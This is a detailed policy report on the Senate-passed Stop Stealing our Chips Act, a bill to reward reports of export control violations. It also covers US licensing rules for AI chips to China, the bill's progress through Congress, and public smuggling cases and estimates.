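# The Stop Stealing our Chips Act: the Senate's bill to reward reports of chip smuggling

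## What the bill does and the export rules it would help enforce

On 20 May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act (S. 1473), a bill by Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner that would pay people for reporting violations of US export controls. Its main target is the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. As of early December 2026, the House of Representatives still has to pass the bill and the president has to sign it before it becomes law.

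### Export controls, licences and BIS

An export control is a legal restriction on sending machines, materials, software or technical know-how abroad. Whether it applies usually depends on where the item is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. Most goods leave the United States without government permission, but the exporter of a controlled item first needs a licence, which authorises a particular transaction, often with conditions. Shipping without a required licence or breaking a licence's conditions is a violation.

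The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses export licences for goods with both civilian and military uses. It also writes the rules and investigates breaches of them. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Congress passed as part of that year's defence bill. BIS specifies which items need a licence, for which countries and for which buyers, in the Export Administration Regulations. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) notes that ECRA lets the agency change these regulations without first asking the public for comments. A rule can therefore change within days, and several have changed in 2026.

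ECRA also lets BIS keep an Entity List of foreign companies, institutions and people that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy, and restrict what anyone may send them. An exporter may need a licence to send a listed company items that it could send without one to an unlisted company in the same country.

The law covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user or a new use within a foreign country. If a Texas supplier ships a server full of AI chips to a company in Kuala Lumpur, that is an export. If the Malaysian company sends the server on to Shenzhen, that is a re-export, and if it sells the server to a Chinese firm's subsidiary across town, that is a transfer. Each step can need its own licence. Chips that have never been in the United States can fall under the rules too, because BIS claims authority over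 certain products that foreign factories make with US technology. For advanced computing chips, that claim applies whatever the destination, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

### Which AI chips need a licence for China

BIS has intermittently tightened its controls on advanced chips since October 2022. It revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), saying it needed to keep China from obtaining technology to modernise its military. AI chips are difficult to control because the same processor can train a shopping assistant or a targeting system, and inspecting the hardware doesn't show which. Senator Mike Rounds, the bill's sponsor, makes a similar case in *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, citing advanced surveillance as well as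 military uses.

Every chip that BIS classes as an advanced computing item needs a licence for export to China. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, meaning that it would normally refuse them. Its rule of 15 January 2026 moved Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and anything weaker to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 on "total processing performance", which combines its speed with the precision of the numbers it handles, and must also stay within a cap on memory bandwidth. More powerful chips still face the presumption of denial.

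Case-by-case review has demanding conditions. The exporter has to certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test a sample from each shipment before it leaves. The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips over the internet, and the application has to list remote users from China and several other countries. This route covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, so a trader in Singapore cannot use it to re-export H200s.

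A Chinese company also cannot avoid the licence requirement by taking delivery in a third country, because advanced chips for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China need a licence anywhere outside the United States. This rule dates from November 2023. After exporters asked whether it still applied, BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

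Under the looser policy, BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, out of 3.4 million that exporters had asked to sell. These figures come from normally confidential licensing data that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on 19 November 2026 in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the period as December 2025 to May 2026 and includes figures by company: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for 31 percent of the approvals, and all are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. That list is separate from the Entity List, and being on it evidently does not rule out a licence.

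Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told the committee in July that there had been "very few" shipments, and Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper line, which includes the H200, to China in its third quarter but has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story. A legal route to China exists in December 2026, but the largest supplier no longer uses it.

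### The rule of November 2026

All of these rules concern physical chips. Until November 2026, US export controls did not generally stop a Chinese company from renting computing power from a data centre abroad. According to the law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed that view in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore lawfully sell a Chinese customer the use of chips that nobody could ship to that customer without a licence.

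On 16 November 2026, BIS filed an interim final rule to narrow this gap. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency takes comments on it. BIS says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. It took effect on 19 November, and comments are open until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

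The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the sender knows that the centre will supply "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that this group has more than 20 countries, including Iran and North Korea. The rule depends on where the customer is based, so it can apply equally to data centres in Norway, Japan and Malaysia, although Johnson describes the data centres themselves as being in the embargoed countries.

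"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 points of total processing performance, added up across all the chips that serve such customers. About 570 chips at the January rule's ceiling of 21,000 would reach that total. According to Morrison Foerster, the count includes all data centres that operate as one linked system, which makes it harder for an operator to stay under the threshold by spreading a customer over several sites. An operator that bought its chips for local customers can also need a licence if it later turns them over to a Chinese one. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or a social media feed displays, are exempt.

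*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, also lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries that BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, the movement of an item to an unauthorised country, buyer or use. Sending advanced chips to any of the five now requires a licence, with an exclusion for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, provided that certain reports reach BIS. The rule makes it harder for chip designers in certain countries to have advanced processors made abroad without a licence. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and that BIS never enforced.

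### What the bill would cover

The bill would reward information about breaches of existing export restrictions, and it adds no new restrictions on chips. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026) covers possible breaches of the part of ECRA that contains the export controls, and of the rules, orders and licences issued under it. Because the bill refers to these rules instead of listing its own restrictions, the conduct that people can report for a reward changes when BIS amends its regulations, without a new vote in Congress.

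For example, suppose an engineer at a data centre in Thailand had reported in October 2026 that a Beijing-based company was renting a thousand H200s there. BIS had long taken the view that renting out the chips was lawful. Under the November rule, the same report about chips that arrive in December could describe a violation, if their supplier knew about the Beijing customer and had no licence. The rule applies only if the supplier knew, and an insider may be the person best placed to show that.

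Reports about older arrangements are less certain to earn an award. Data centres that already served such customers before 19 November have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, and the rule's stated consequence for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions". The bill pays an award only if there is a fine, so a person who reported such an operator would receive nothing if BIS only cut it off from new chips. Morrison Foerster also consider some of BIS's claims in the rule about the legality of earlier data centre arrangements contestable, so cases about the past could be slow to produce a fine, or might never produce one.

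Export rules can also loosen. In mid-2025, a report that H200s had reached Tencent would have pointed strongly to smuggling, but in late 2026 the exporter may hold a licence for the shipment. Such a tip could still be useful, because the bill covers breaches of a licence's terms. An employee could report, for example, that a licensed Chinese buyer was letting a prohibited party log in to its chips, or that an exporter had given BIS false supply figures. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's release suggests that the licensed trade deserves watching too, saying that Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its sales to Chinese companies.

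In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to certain affiliates of listed companies, then suspended the change that November. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a sale to an unlisted affiliate does not break the rules solely because the buyer is affiliated with a listed company. Afterwards it might, unless BIS extends the suspension again. People with inside knowledge of a deal will often be unable to tell whether it breaks the rules. Under the bill, they need only provide information on a *possible* violation, and BIS makes the legal judgement.

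Despite its title, the bill covers more than chips. Its findings cover violations of export control law in general, "especially" the diversion of leading-edge AI chips. The provisions that would create the programme do not mention chips, and the bill does not direct BIS to deal with chip cases first. A report about aircraft parts for Russia or machine tools for Iran would qualify on the same terms, as long as the item came under ECRA. Reports about fighter jets or missiles would not qualify, because the State Department licenses those under a separate law. The bill also covers attempts and conspiracies, and its reporting portal would take tips about items that someone is about to ship.

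### How the reward would work

A whistleblower reward buys information that the government cannot easily get for itself. A customs form can look regular while the buyer named on it is a shell company. The people who know better are the salesman who took the order, the bookkeeper who saw where the money came from or the technician who found the racks empty, and they can lose their jobs and perhaps their careers if they speak up. A reward gives them a reason to do so, and because it comes out of the fine, the government pays only when a case has brought in money. The Senator Mike Rounds statement names as the model the programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, which pays for tips about securities fraud.

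The Senate-passed text gives the Secretary of Commerce, in practice BIS, 120 days after enactment to set up the programme. Individuals of any nationality, with some exclusions such as people on the Entity List, could submit original information through a secure website or anonymously. Original information means facts or analysis of their own that the Secretary did not already have and had not asked for. The Secretary would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if it was, to open a formal investigation. If the information led to a fine, the Secretary could pay the whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the amount collected. The money would come from a new Treasury account, the Export Compliance Accountability Fund, which would take in fines from cases that depended on whistleblowers' information. The bill would bar employers from punishing whistleblowers for reporting and require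 Commerce Department staff to keep their identities confidential, with exceptions for legal proceedings and for sharing with other agencies.

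## How the bill passed the Senate and what has happened to it since

### From the first draft to a House committee vote

Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, and Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the bill on 10 April 2025. Warner argued that export control violations too often go unreported. To show the scale of smuggling, the senators cited reports of at least eight Chinese networks that had each handled transactions worth more than $100 million (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Introduce Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American AI Chips*, 2025). The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export control legislation, and stayed there for 13 months.

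Meanwhile, Rounds pursued a whistleblower programme through a spending bill. On 10 July 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee, which drafts the annual bills that fund the government, endorsed an amendment by Rounds and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase*, the amendment asked the Commerce Department to send Congress a plan for a programme at BIS, covering who could claim a reward, how BIS would decide on rewards, how agencies would work together and how to protect whistleblowers. It also encouraged BIS to set up secure reporting channels and put resources into credible tips.

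This requested a plan but did not create a programme. It was also narrower than Rounds's own bill, which covers everything under ECRA, because it dealt only with advanced semiconductors and AI chips going to "foreign adversaries". The committee then postponed its vote on the whole spending bill because of a dispute over where to build the FBI's new headquarters. BIS had asked for $303 million for that fiscal year, $132 million more than the year before, and wanted most of the increase for enforcement.

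Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 6322, in the House of Representatives on 28 November 2025. He and his Democratic partner, Julie Johnson of Texas, announced it five days later. The Office of Rep. Tom Kean, Jr.'s *Kean, Johnson Introduce Bill to Protect American AI Chips* (2025) argues for the bill on the grounds that BIS often lacks the timely and credible information it needs to spot violations and open investigations.

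The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up H.R. 6322 on 22 April 2026, at a meeting where it considered 22 measures, most of them about export controls. It adopted one amendment to the bill by voice vote and then voted 43 to 1 to recommend that the full House pass it. That margin is less striking given that ten of the 22 measures had no votes against them, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Members of both parties were willing to strengthen enforcement that day, but they disagreed more about other bills. A bill to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment passed by 36 to 8, and one that would let the State, Defense and Energy departments propose their own export rules passed by only 25 to 19.

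Several of the other bills would affect how well a reward programme worked. One would raise the civil penalties for export control violations, which could increase awards, since each award is a share of the fine. Another would give the government ten years to bring a case. Others would station more BIS export control officers abroad, help the agency hire technical experts and replace its outdated computer systems. Because these are separate bills, Congress could create the whistleblower programme without passing any of them.

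### Passage without a recorded vote

The Senate passed S. 1473 late on the evening of Wednesday 20 May 2026. The Banking Committee had not voted on the bill, so the Senate discharged the committee, meaning it took the bill from the committee and brought it straight to the floor.

The Senate then adopted amendment 5445, a substitute amendment, which replaced the bill's whole text but kept its number. The version that Rounds and Warner introduced in April 2025 is therefore out of date, and so are summaries based on it. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), which announced the bill's passage, may be one of these. It describes the bill's provisions in the same words as the April 2025 announcement, so it is a poor guide to what the substitute changed. It also repeats the figure of eight smuggling networks,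 which was more than a year old by then.

The Senate did all this by unanimous consent. A senator asks the Senate to take a step, such as passing a bill, and the Senate takes it unless even one senator objects. Party leaders' staff normally check with every senator's office beforehand. The Senate passes many bills this way because a full debate and a recorded vote can take days.

Warner's office and Rocco's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, an announcement by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, both called the passage unanimous. This is correct in that no senator objected. But there was no roll call, so nobody can say how many senators favoured the bill, how many had read it, or how many had doubts but decided that objecting was not worthwhile. A vote of 100 to 0 would have been much stronger evidence of support.

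Any senator could have stopped the bill by objecting, and none did. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, could have kept it in his committee that way. If a chip company or the White House was working hard against the bill in May, it failed to get a single senator to object.

### Supporters and opponents

Members of both parties openly support the bill. The House bill's original cosponsors included John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. Another was Lisa McClain, a member of the Republican leadership who chairs the House Republican Conference. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking website, lists at least seven more cosponsors, including the Republicans Rick Crawford, Darin LaHood and Michael Lawler and the Democrats Josh Gottheimer and Doris Matsui.

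Their reasons differ somewhat. Krishnamoorthi expects a whistleblower programme to reveal facts the government now misses, while Moolenaar stressed protection from retaliation for people who witness smuggling. Johnson pointed to the chip companies in her district, where Texas Instruments has its headquarters. She presented the bill as a way to protect such companies' supply chains, although whistleblowers could also report those companies.

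Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, has endorsed the bill. In May, its executive director, Eric Gastfriend, urged the House to pass it quickly and send it to President Trump.

Declared opponents are hard to find. One member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted no, but the committee's summary gives only vote totals, without names or reasons. Neither Nvidia nor the White House seems to have taken a public position on this bill, though both have fought other chip legislation. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House backing, to remove the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. That campaign is weak evidence of their views on whistleblowers, because the whistleblower bill would not stop any sale that is legal now. A company that follows the rules would lose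 no customers, though it would have to be more careful about how it treated employees who reported problems.

### Waiting in the House

When the Senate sends over a bill, the House can refer it to a committee or hold it "at the desk", where it waits until the House's leaders decide to bring it up. The House held S. 1473 at the desk in May 2026 and has not passed it since.

The bill would reach the president fastest if the House passed the Senate's text unchanged. House leaders often bring up bills with little opposition under a procedure called suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes and allows no floor amendments but requires the support of two-thirds of the members voting. A bill that passed committee 43 to 1 could probably reach that threshold. The more likely obstacles are a lack of floor time or House members wanting to keep their own version of the programme.

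If the House changed S. 1473, the Senate would have to agree to the changes. H.R. 6322 is further from becoming law, because neither the full House nor the Senate has passed it.

### Kean's attempt to use the defence bill

Kean also tried to attach the programme to this year's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which was almost certain to become law because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Members are reluctant to vote against a bill with provisions like the 5 to 7 percent pay raise for service members in this year's House version (House Republicans, 2026). Sponsors of other legislation therefore try to add their bills to the NDAA. ECRA became law that way in 2018.

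*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Kean, 2026), dated 18 June 2026, proposed adding the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act to the House NDAA as a new subtitle. Like the Senate bill, the amendment would have put a section 1761A into ECRA with a reward programme, a fund and protection for whistleblowers. Some details differed from the Senate-passed text. For example, the amendment would have given the Secretary 180 days to set up the programme, while the Senate bill allows 120.

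The House does not appear to have voted on it. In July, the House Rules Committee allowed members to offer only the NDAA amendments on a list it printed. *H.R. 8800*, the House Republican Cloakroom's guide to the floor amendments, lists no whistleblower amendment under Kean's or Johnson's name. Its only entry for Kean is an amendment to fund research on counter-drone technology for the Army.

The NDAA that the House passed on 22 July 2026 almost certainly lacks the whistleblower programme, which does not seem to have entered the bill by another route. The House started from the same committee text that Kean had wanted to amend. The Rules Committee arranged for the text of one separate bill to be added automatically after the vote, but that was S. 1383, an unrelated measure.

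The amendment's omission is weak evidence of opposition to the idea. The Rules Committee numbered the filed amendments past 1,300, and the rule gives no reasons for leaving any of them out. Export controls also fall under the Foreign Affairs Committee, while the Armed Services Committee writes the NDAA, so the leaders may have preferred to deal with the subject elsewhere.

### Three other chip bills and the dispute over Nvidia

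In the Senate, three different export control bills got much further with the defence bill. Senators put them in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the leaders handling a bill put together so that the Senate can consider them as a group. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported the move in July, along with China's objections. News stories about "the chip bills" in the NDAA usually mean these three, and the Stop Stealing our Chips Act is not one of them. Faisal describes what each would do:

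- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell line, a generation ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department make companies track the location of the advanced AI chips they ship abroad, or monitor stocks of them.
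- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of advanced chipmaking machines, including those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give partner countries 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

These bills would change what companies may sell and how they must track it, while the whistleblower bill would change how BIS learns of violations. The two approaches could reinforce each other, since reports of breaches of any new rules that BIS issued under ECRA could also earn rewards. Under such rules, for instance, an employee could earn a reward for reporting that a data centre had falsified its chip inventory.

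For much of the year it was unclear whether the three bills would survive negotiations between the two chambers. Nvidia's success against the Gain AI Act in 2025 was a warning to their sponsors. But in November 2026 anger at Nvidia grew in both parties, and many Republicans signalled they would support tighter export controls, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. The same month, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the confidential figures on chip licences for China.

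On 3 December Scott backed the three bills. It was the first time he had signalled support, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal, drawing on Bloomberg, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them.

Scott gave his approval shortly before opening a televised hearing with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang acknowledged at the hearing that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China. Jim Banks, the Republican senator behind the AI OVERWATCH Act, accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier bill, and suggested that Huang now claimed to support it. Huang said he did not recall the comment.

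The dispute has improved the prospects of export control bills in general, and it probably helps the whistleblower bill too. After Huang's testimony, it would be hard to oppose a reward programme on the ground that there is no smuggling to report. But the senators have mostly focused on the other three bills, and there is no sign that the whistleblower bill is getting similar attention.

### What could still happen in this Congress

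The final NDAA was not yet public on 5 December 2026. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the version passed by the full House with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. Faisal reported on 4 December that negotiators might release the agreed text within days. The House Armed Services Committee's collection of documents on the bill, *FY27 NDAA Resources*, has only material from the House's own stage of the process.

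The whistleblower programme could still be in the agreed text. In recent years, negotiators have often added legislation that was in neither chamber's version of the defence bill, and this programme has already passed the Senate and won a House committee's approval. Scott held out until December on the other three bills, but his committee lost control of this one in May. However, Faisal's report on the export control measures that the leaders had agreed to include does not mention the programme, so it is safer to assume that it is not in the package. If it is included, it will appear in the published text as a new section 1761A of ECRA.

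If negotiators included the bill, they would also have to choose between the Senate's version and the House's, or combine them. If they leave it out, the House can still take up S. 1473 separately, but has little time to do so. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not become law by then lapses. Rounds and Warner would then have to reintroduce theirs, and the Senate would have to pass it again.

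## How restricted chips are smuggled and how cases come to light

In the cases that US prosecutors have made public, smuggling starts with a sale that looks ordinary. Nvidia sells mainly to established partners, including Super Micro Computer and Lenovo, which build its chips into servers. These partners sell to data centre operators and resellers. A smuggler has to pose as one of those customers, or find one who will cooperate, and then move the chips to China without the seller or the US government finding out.

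### From the seller to the final user

A smuggler first needs a buyer with no obvious link to China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the two routes its researchers consider most likely. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud computing company, order much larger quantities directly from server builders or chipmakers, and re-export some of them.

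Sales staff may be the first to notice a problem, because they deal with the buyer and can see whether it has a plausible reason to order such equipment. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), prosecutors in a Florida case say the nominal buyer was Janford Realtor, a property company that had never completed a property deal.

The buyer then lies about who will use the chips, often in a signed certificate. Someone at the buying company usually knows the certificate is false, and a bookkeeper may be able to tell from the payments. In a Texas case, a Hong Kong logistics company wired $1.5 million to a Houston company on 15 January 2025. Two days later, The Wire China reports from court documents, the Houston company paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on Nvidia hardware and told Lenovo the chips were for an AI company in Thailand.

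Next the chips pass through a country that attracts less suspicion, such as Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore or Taiwan. Workers often repackage them on the way. Chinese chip sellers have told reporters that they label shipments as tea or toys, and in the Texas case the export papers described Nvidia hardware as "adapters". Freight forwarders and warehouse workers handle the goods at this stage. The man accused of running the Texas relabelling operation gave instructions in a group chat with 20 to 30 members, any of whom could have reported it.

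Workers at the data centre that supposedly bought the chips know whether the servers arrived and whether the building has the space and power to run them. In the largest case so far, prosecutors say the buyer could not have stored or used the huge number of servers it was ordering.

Once the chips are in China, brokers sell them fairly openly because Chinese law does not forbid it. The CNAS researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The bill would let a broker in Shenzhen report smuggling, but people who profit from the trade have little reason to expose it, except perhaps to hurt a competitor.

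Some steps in this chain can be legal. US export controls do not stop anyone from selling AI chips to a Chinese company's branch inside the United States (McGuire, 2026, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). In November 2026 a CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the US had leased or resold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A salesman who handles only the first, domestic sale may therefore see nothing unlawful, even if the chips later end up in China. Someone may need to know about two or three of the steps to recognise a violation.

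### Four criminal cases and how they began

On 8 December 2025 federal prosecutors in Houston announced that they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H200 chips and slightly older H100 chips from the same line between October 2024 and May 2025. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* says Hsu and the company received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. Prosecutors also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who have pleaded not guilty.

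The first delivery went smoothly. Hsu told Lenovo that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier carried the chips from North Carolina to New York, Singapore and then Hong Kong. In February 2025, BIS agents in Atlanta detained part of a second order worth $55.6 million. The network then began using warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that Gong had workers there cover Nvidia's labels with the invented brand name "SANDKYAN".

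In early May, agents "received information" about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse that were bound for China. Two days later BIS sent in an undercover agent, and soon afterwards agents quietly removed the chips. The smugglers apparently thought thieves had taken them. Someone linked to the Hong Kong buyer offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom. A team came to check that the chips were genuine, and the money arrived in a government-controlled bank account. When the smugglers came back with three lorries, agents detained the goods.

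Erich Grunewald, a researcher who studies chip smuggling, told The Wire China that someone had tipped off the authorities purely out of goodwill, and he used the case to argue for the whistleblower bill. But the public documents do not identify the source, who could instead have been a paid informant or a company. If Grunewald is right, the case shows that a tip can expose a smuggling network and that at least one person was willing to give one without a reward.

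In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, and that servers worth at least $510 million went to China in a few weeks in April and May 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, many of the servers travelled from the United States through Taiwan to the buyer's country, where a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes.

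The broker Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. The third defendant, Steven Chang, who ran Super Micro's Taiwan office, is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, and the company has cut ties with all three.

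The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement how investigators first learned of the scheme. BIS put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer long before the indictment became public, so the government evidently had suspicions by then. The evidence includes surveillance footage of Sun and another broker preparing fake servers for an inspection.

**Georgia.** Later that month, prosecutors in Atlanta charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to smuggle chips to China through Thailand. In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California company in the name of a Thai firm. The order included 600 servers with a chip that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate saying the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

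The sale failed because the companies involved became suspicious. When English asked the server company to include Zheng and Kelly in an email discussion of its compliance review, the company replied that Zheng's business was in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai firm was on the email. The chipmaker then tried and failed to confirm who would use the chips in Thailand. That April, English allegedly tried to order another 500 servers for a second Thai firm, but that deal also failed.

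The charges came almost two years later. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* does not say whether either company reported the orders or investigators learned of them another way. All three men are presumed innocent, and no chips appear to have reached China through these orders.

In November 2025 the Department of Justice announced charges in a Florida case against two US citizens and two Chinese nationals for conspiring to export Nvidia chips. The supposed buyer was Janford Realtor. *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) describes the alleged route, which ran from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand to China. The case involves about 400 A100s, an older chip, and is far smaller than the Super Micro allegations.

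In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips had entered China. In October, US authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company on allegations that he helped smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

Of the four cases, only the Texas one has a public sign that a tip was important. This is weak evidence about how often tips matter, because prosecutors often have good reason to leave the source of their first lead out of charging documents, especially if the source is an employee who could be fired.

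Journalists have also made suspected cases public. Bloomberg and The New York Times investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 AI chips, by late 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Jensen Huang told senators at the December hearing that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, and the Justice Department is also investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

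### How many chips reach China

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from known cases and from what sellers in China offer. The CNAS report estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It assigned ranges to reported figures, such as order sizes and the number of front companies, and ran a computer simulation thousands of times to see what totals those ranges produced. At the median, smuggled chips would have provided about 10 percent of the computing power that China acquired that year for training AI models, though estimates ranged from 1 to 40 percent.

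The best estimate so far of how much AI computing power has been smuggled into China comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. It covers 2024 and 2025 and measures computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip faster than an H100 counts as more than one. The median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of all the AI computing power in China, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

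Epoch reached this figure by combining two estimates, with more weight on the first. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing or been diverted. It discounts that total for allegations that may be false, then scales it up for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of chip sellers in China by how much each one seems to sell, then adds an amount for buyers who import chips without a broker, which gives about 700,000.

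The table compares these estimates with one by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, who extended the CNAS figure to 2025. Epoch converted all the numbers to H100-equivalents, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | uses the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
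| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch's calculation from Chinese sellers uses several CNAS assumptions.

Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for roughly 90 percent of the alleged diversion in Epoch's other calculation. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of Super Micro servers reached China. Epoch assumes between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, partly because the indictment says that "most" of the servers went there. That is a reasonable reading, but no court has tested it. Megaspeed has not been convicted of anything, and Epoch's model allows that none of Megaspeed's missing chips may have been smuggled.

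The most important number is the share of smuggling that has come to light, and it is close to a guess. Epoch uses a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, drawing on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. The share also affects how useful the whistleblower bill could be. If it is 80 percent, new tips would mostly help BIS prove cases it has already heard of, but if it is 10 percent, many schemes are known only to the people involved.

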